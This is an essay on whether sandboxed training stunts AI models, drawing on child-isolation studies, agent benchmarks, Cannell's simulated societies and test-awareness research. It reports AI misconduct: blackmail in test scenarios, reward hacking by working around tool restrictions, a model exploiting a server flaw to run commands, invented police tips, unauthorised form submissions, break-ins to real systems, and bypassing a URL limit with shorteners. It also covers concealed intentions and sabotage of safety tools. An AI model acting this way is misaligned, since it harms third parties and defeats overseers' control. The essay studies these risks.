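In *WebShop* (2022), Shunyu Yao, Howard Chen and colleagues tested whether agents trained on an imitation shopping website could use real ones. They built an online shop with 1.18 million real product listings, where an agent had to find and buy an item that matched a customer's instructions. The best agent succeeded in 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for skilled people. The researchers then tried agents on the live Amazon and eBay websites without further training, and some of their skill carried over. But those websites resemble the practice shop, and the agents received the pages in the simple format they had trained on, so the result is weaker evidence of how agents would perform on kinds of websites that their training didn't imitate.

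The best case for live training comes from *DeepResearcher* (2025), in which Yuxiang Zheng, Dayuan Fu and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on the live web. It scored up to 7.2 points higher than agents trained with a fixed local collection of documents. The researchers concluded that training on the real web is a fundamental part of building a capable research agent.

This result seriously challenges the claim that live access is unnecessary, but the comparison changed several things at once. The rival agents had learned to search collections such as Wikipedia, which are much narrower and tidier than a cached copy of the web. The systems also differed in their training data and in how they read web pages. DeepResearcher's advantage may therefore have come from the variety and disorder of the pages it saw, and a large enough cache could supply much of that. Its developers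 also stored search results and reused them for repeated queries, so even its live training relied partly on cached material.

No lab appears to have published a comparison between a frontier model trained offline and the same model trained with live internet access. UNN cites TechCrunch as saying that nobody yet knows how OpenAI's strategy compares with letting models use the open internet. The difference can't be worked out from the benchmark scores of newly released models, because each model differs from its predecessor in size, data and much else. A model that began training before the policy changed may also have practised on live websites for part of its training.

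A fair test would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, one on live websites and the other on stored and simulated versions. Researchers would then test both on live websites that neither had used. If the offline copy did worse, they could let it practise on the live web for a while and test it again. If it then caught up as easily as Held and Hein's passive kittens did, it would have lacked practice rather than suffered lasting harm. OpenAI's policy rules out this experiment for its frontier models because one copy would need live access during training. Researchers could still run it with smaller models that pose less risk.

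## What isolation during development would cost and what it would protect

The worry about closed training environments is that intelligence needs interaction and a sandbox withholds interaction, so a system that develops in one will be stunted unless its developers let it out. The conclusion follows only if "interaction" means the same thing in both premises, so in the table we check both premises under the same meaning.

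| Meaning of "interaction" | Does a learner need it? | Does a sandbox withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the learner's own actions | Probably, for many skills | Not if it contains programs that respond |
| Exchange with someone who answers and teaches | Children do; unknown for AI systems | Only if the developer keeps everyone else out |
| Contact with live outside systems | Nobody has shown that it does | Yes |

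The premises that learners need interaction and that a sandbox withholds it are not both clearly true in any row of the table. The evidence for the first comes from babies who bat at toys, deaf children without a shared language, and programs that learn to recover from their own mistakes. All of them needed a response from something or someone close by. A sandbox does withhold interaction with websites and company servers, but the evidence is not about that kind of interaction.

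The argument that a model must either be released or be stunted is strongest when applied to exchange with a teacher. Children do badly without such exchange, and a developer could build a sandbox where nobody answers the model. But a developer who finds that a sandbox lacks something can add it, so stunting and release are not the only options.

One version of the worry is still valid, because a closed environment can respond only with what its builders have recorded or know how to program. A model can't learn from a simulator whether an untested drug works, for example. People could run the trial outside and give the model the results, so it would have data from a real intervention without being connected to anything.

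"Stunted" is also ambiguous, since it can mean lacking knowledge or being less able to acquire it. A model trained offline won't know how a website changed last week, but it could find out with a few minutes of access. Some of the children in the famous cases of childhood isolation had a worse problem, because they could no longer easily learn what they had missed.

### The child and the model compared

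| | Isolated child | Model trained offline |
|---|---|---|
| What it lacks | Conversation, care, things to handle, often food | Live outside systems, and whatever the stored pages and simulations leave out |
| When the isolation begins | Usually in infancy | After pretraining |
| Record of human culture | Little or none | Very large |
| Sensitive period | Likely for grammar and sharp vision, disputed for general ability | Found in small image networks given blurred pictures, untested for missing interaction |
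| Recovery | Often large, seldom complete | Untested, but developers can go back to a saved copy |
| Suffering | Certain | Unknown |

The timing of the isolation matters most. The model is isolated only after pretraining, so it is more like a trainee pilot who has studied the manuals and now practises in a flight simulator than it is like Genie. Nobody thinks the simulator stunts the pilot. But the comparison is too favourable to the model, because the trainee has also spent some twenty years moving about in the world.

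Much of what hurt the children, such as beatings and hunger, has no counterpart in a sandbox. Even in the Bucharest trial, nobody could say which part of an adult's attention the children had needed.

### Upbringing and conduct

Isolation might also affect how a learner treats others, and the evidence from animals and children is stronger for this effect. Harlow's isolated monkeys could not play with other monkeys, though they solved puzzles about as well. Among the Romanian adoptees in England, very low IQs became less common with age, while social difficulties lasted into adulthood.

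*Feral Intelligence*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger echoesofvastness, criticises training that penalises a model for describing its own uncertainty, reasoning or goals. It compares such training to raising a child "in silence". A caregiver who reflects a baby's feelings back teaches the baby that those feelings matter. A model penalised for describing its equivalent states, the essay argues, will learn to hide these things rather than change them. The essay calls a system "feral" if it has learned to mask its goals in this way. It recommends rewarding honest disclosure, letting models practise cooperating in simulated social settings, and giving them "safe sandboxes" where they can explore without penalty. The model would still be developing in a closed environment, though a gentler one.

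The claim about hiding doesn't depend on the comparison with children. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and concealing a fault can raise it as much as removing the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a precaution against a similar danger. When Anthropic built a program to monitor its reinforcement-learning environments, it adapted the program to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. The essay has less support for its suggestion that early fine-tuning is a critical period, and it describes no experiment on this.

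In the conversation *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, Gopnik observes that every generation of parents has to give children good goals for an environment the parents can't foresee. AI developers face the same difficulty, and she thinks caregiving may be a useful metaphor for it.

Some AI researchers argue that interaction with other agents also matters for ability. They think the main obstacle to progress is now generating new data rather than absorbing it, and that groups do this better than individuals because rivals force one another to improve and learners copy and build on what others have found. For example, programs have mastered the video games StarCraft II and Capture the Flag by training with and against other programs. Their rivals and partners were all inside the game, so social learning is compatible with a sealed environment.

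*AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) proposed virtual worlds modelled loosely on preschools, where an AI system at an early stage would be taught and assessed much as small children are. One reason, according to a reader's *Paper Summary*, is that the Turing test requires an adult's knowledge and is too hard for a beginner. The system would in effect be in a sandbox, but it would still interact with teachers.

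Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argued that training data and procedure shape a sufficiently capable AI more than its hardware, learning algorithm or network design do. A critic replied in the comments that the effect of upbringing depends on innate drives, and that children play together because they have a drive to play. The critic said a rock in a loving family remains a rock, and a robot running AlphaZero's method might find the chessboard and play against itself for ten years. Viteri suggested a "kindergarten phase" in which language models exchange messages while they train. He reasoned that a model that lied would get fewer useful replies, so honesty would be an advantage. The critic answered that communication doesn't always make people honest, since some sociopaths communicate as much as anybody.

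I think the critic is right that company affects a learner only if the learner has motives that respond to it. The environment still matters, but a developer who provides playmates must also give the learner a desire to play with them.

The text a language model learns from shapes its behaviour, somewhat as an upbringing does. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that blackmail occurred in up to 96% of the relevant test scenarios. Anthropic at first suspected its later training but now thinks the cause was already present in the pretrained model, which had been trained on many stories about evil AI. The later training had focused on conversation and failed to suppress the behaviour when the model worked as an agent with tools. If this explanation is correct, the behaviour came from human culture, and more time on the internet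 would hardly have corrected it.

### What a faulty environment teaches

A model also forms habits in the environments where it trains after pretraining. The Tribune reports that in October 2026 Anthropic found that some of its training environments had rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. According to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, the models may have come to expect a reward for finding loopholes.

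Even one rule-breaking attempt can cause this. Suppose a task is impossible under its rules, and a model makes 16 attempts. In 15 it stops and reports the problem, which scores 0. In the other it breaks a rule, gets the result and scores 1. The average score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. Under the method DeepSeek used, the attempt that broke the rule gets an adjustment of about +3.9 and each honest attempt gets about −0.26. Training then makes the model more likely to break the rule and less likely to stop and report the problem.

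Search Engine Journal reports that many of the cases Anthropic disclosed began with unclear or impossible tasks. After running into an error in a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the server that would return any file, including the script's own code. It used a flaw in that code to run commands and finish the calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. Its instructions had not forbidden submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

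A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a model trained on real coding environments learned to cheat. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether cheating broke a rule as well as on which actions earned the reward.

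Whether an environment is well designed is therefore a separate question from whether it is closed. Isolation would have protected the university's server during training, but a model trained in isolation with the same faulty scoring would have kept the same habit after release. Isolation can even make the scoring problem worse, because a copied website may lack pages that a task needs, making the task impossible. Developers can reduce this risk by checking that tasks are possible and by rewarding a model that stops and explains why it can't continue. Anthropic is fixing or removing the environments it found to be at fault.

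### A sealed society

The engineer Jake Cannell accepts that a mind needs to grow up among others, but he would seal the whole society off from the outside world. His *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes "simboxes", simulated worlds where artificial agents are born, learn, cooperate and compete to survive. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, a later one might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be lifelike fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology.

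Human judges would watch the agents, inspect their thoughts and rate how closely each one's actions matched what the others would want. The agents would never see these ratings, so they could not learn to please the judges. In the final test, an agent that had gained supreme power would choose between ruling alone forever and sacrificing itself to bring all the others back. The judges could then take the other agents out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

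In Cannell's design, each agent starts by seeking power over what happens to it, since this helps it learn almost anything. As it learns to predict other agents, it forms a model of what they want, and the design then connects that model to the agent's own motives. The connection has to form at the right stage, much as a chick has to imprint on the right object. Cannell expects an agent's ratings to fluctuate as it develops, because even the kindest adults may once have been selfish children.

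Cannell's case for safety rests on an idea close to Chollet's, that a mind can't go far beyond its culture. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato and would more likely become a farmer. Agents that had never heard of computers could have a very powerful design and still be harmless. Cannell therefore expects isolation to hold the agents back and counts this as a benefit. It need not hold back the finished system, because developers would use the simbox to test a design and then train a new system of that design on real-world data.

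That last step is the weakest. Cannell also argues that a mind is shaped mostly by the data it learns from. If so, a design that produced kind agents in a fantasy village might produce something different after reading the internet. The test would be more informative if the simulated society closely resembled a real one, but researchers have made little progress in checking this. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have paid too little attention to how design choices affect societies simulated with language models, which makes it harder to tell whether the simulations are realistic.

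Cannell's plan also requires agents that don't suspect they are in a simulation. He worries that an agent that expected judgement after death would have a selfish reason to behave well, so the designers would have to write religions in which the gods did not reward kindness. He advises against testing an agent that has read much of the internet, which rules out every current language model.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

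Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people found tests easier to spot in transcripts of agents at work, the kind of test usually run in a sandbox. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well over a year old, and newer models may do better.

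A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. TechRadar reports that Anthropic researchers found signals linked to concealment and strategic manipulation in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, and that these did not always show in its answers. If a model behaves well because it believes someone is watching, its sandbox record will make it look safer than it is.

The opposite mistake, treating a real environment as a simulation, has already done damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error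 to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic found that they also tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real.

Here the belief that nothing was real made the models behave worse. A model that has long practised in environments where a break-in hurts nobody may have learned to treat every target as pretend. That would be a real drawback of isolation, unrelated to intelligence. But this explanation is only a conjecture, because the models had also been told that they were in a simulation, and nobody has compared them with models trained on live systems.

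Developers could try to train a model to act as if every environment were real. Its behaviour would then depend less on whether it had recognised a test. But security testers need a model to attack practice targets to measure what it can do, and a model trained this way might refuse.

### Letting a model out in stages

A developer can also widen a model's contact with the world gradually. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Early users give a model real work with real consequences, so their experience is better evidence of how it will behave than another test would be. If offline training has given the model too little practice, this will also become clear while few people depend on it. The model learns little from this unless the developer uses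 the results in further training.

The mathematics of imitation suggests that correction, as in DAgger, is most useful when a supervisor can fix a mistake soon after it happens. Exposure in stages should therefore suit work that someone can check and undo, such as drafting an order that a person must approve. It is much less suitable for payments and published statements.

Supervisors also have to notice the mistake, and so far they have been slow. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it more than ten weeks later, on 28 September. The police department's filter had marked the tip as spam, but the department still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in from January, which the company found in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case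 as serious. In tests, its new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped all the October cases, though Anthropic already knew about those cases.

A cautious first stage might let a model read live pages without submitting anything. Even this needs care, because requesting a page also sends information out. Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its tools accept, partly to block attacks, but several Claude models got around the limit with free URL shorteners.

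If AI models had a sensitive period for learning from live systems, even careful exposure after training would come too late. No experiment has found such a period, and agents first trained in DreamGym's imitation environments did not learn more slowly later.

### Whether isolation could wrong the system itself

Few published works discuss whether isolation could harm the AI system, but Cannell does so briefly. He writes that we should treat simulated minds as we would want to be treated in their place, but that for now we must balance this against the danger of losing control to a selfish intelligence. He suggests avoiding or faking pain where possible, and storing the agents instead of deleting them so that someone could revive them later. He estimates that storing a human-sized mind would cost about $100 a year at 2022 prices, and that running one on efficient future hardware would take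 about 10 watts, or roughly $10 worth of electricity a year. His plan depends on deceiving the agents about their world, which many people would resent in their place, but he doesn't discuss whether this would be wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a model welfare assessment that examined what the models seemed to prefer. Given the choice to opt out, Opus 4 took on most harmless tasks and avoided harmful ones. Anthropic was not confident that such preferences reveal anything about whether the model has welfare, and the assessment did not cover closed training environments.

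A child in a locked room suffers partly because children are born wanting company. A model could miss what the sandbox withholds in the same way only if its training had led it to want those things.
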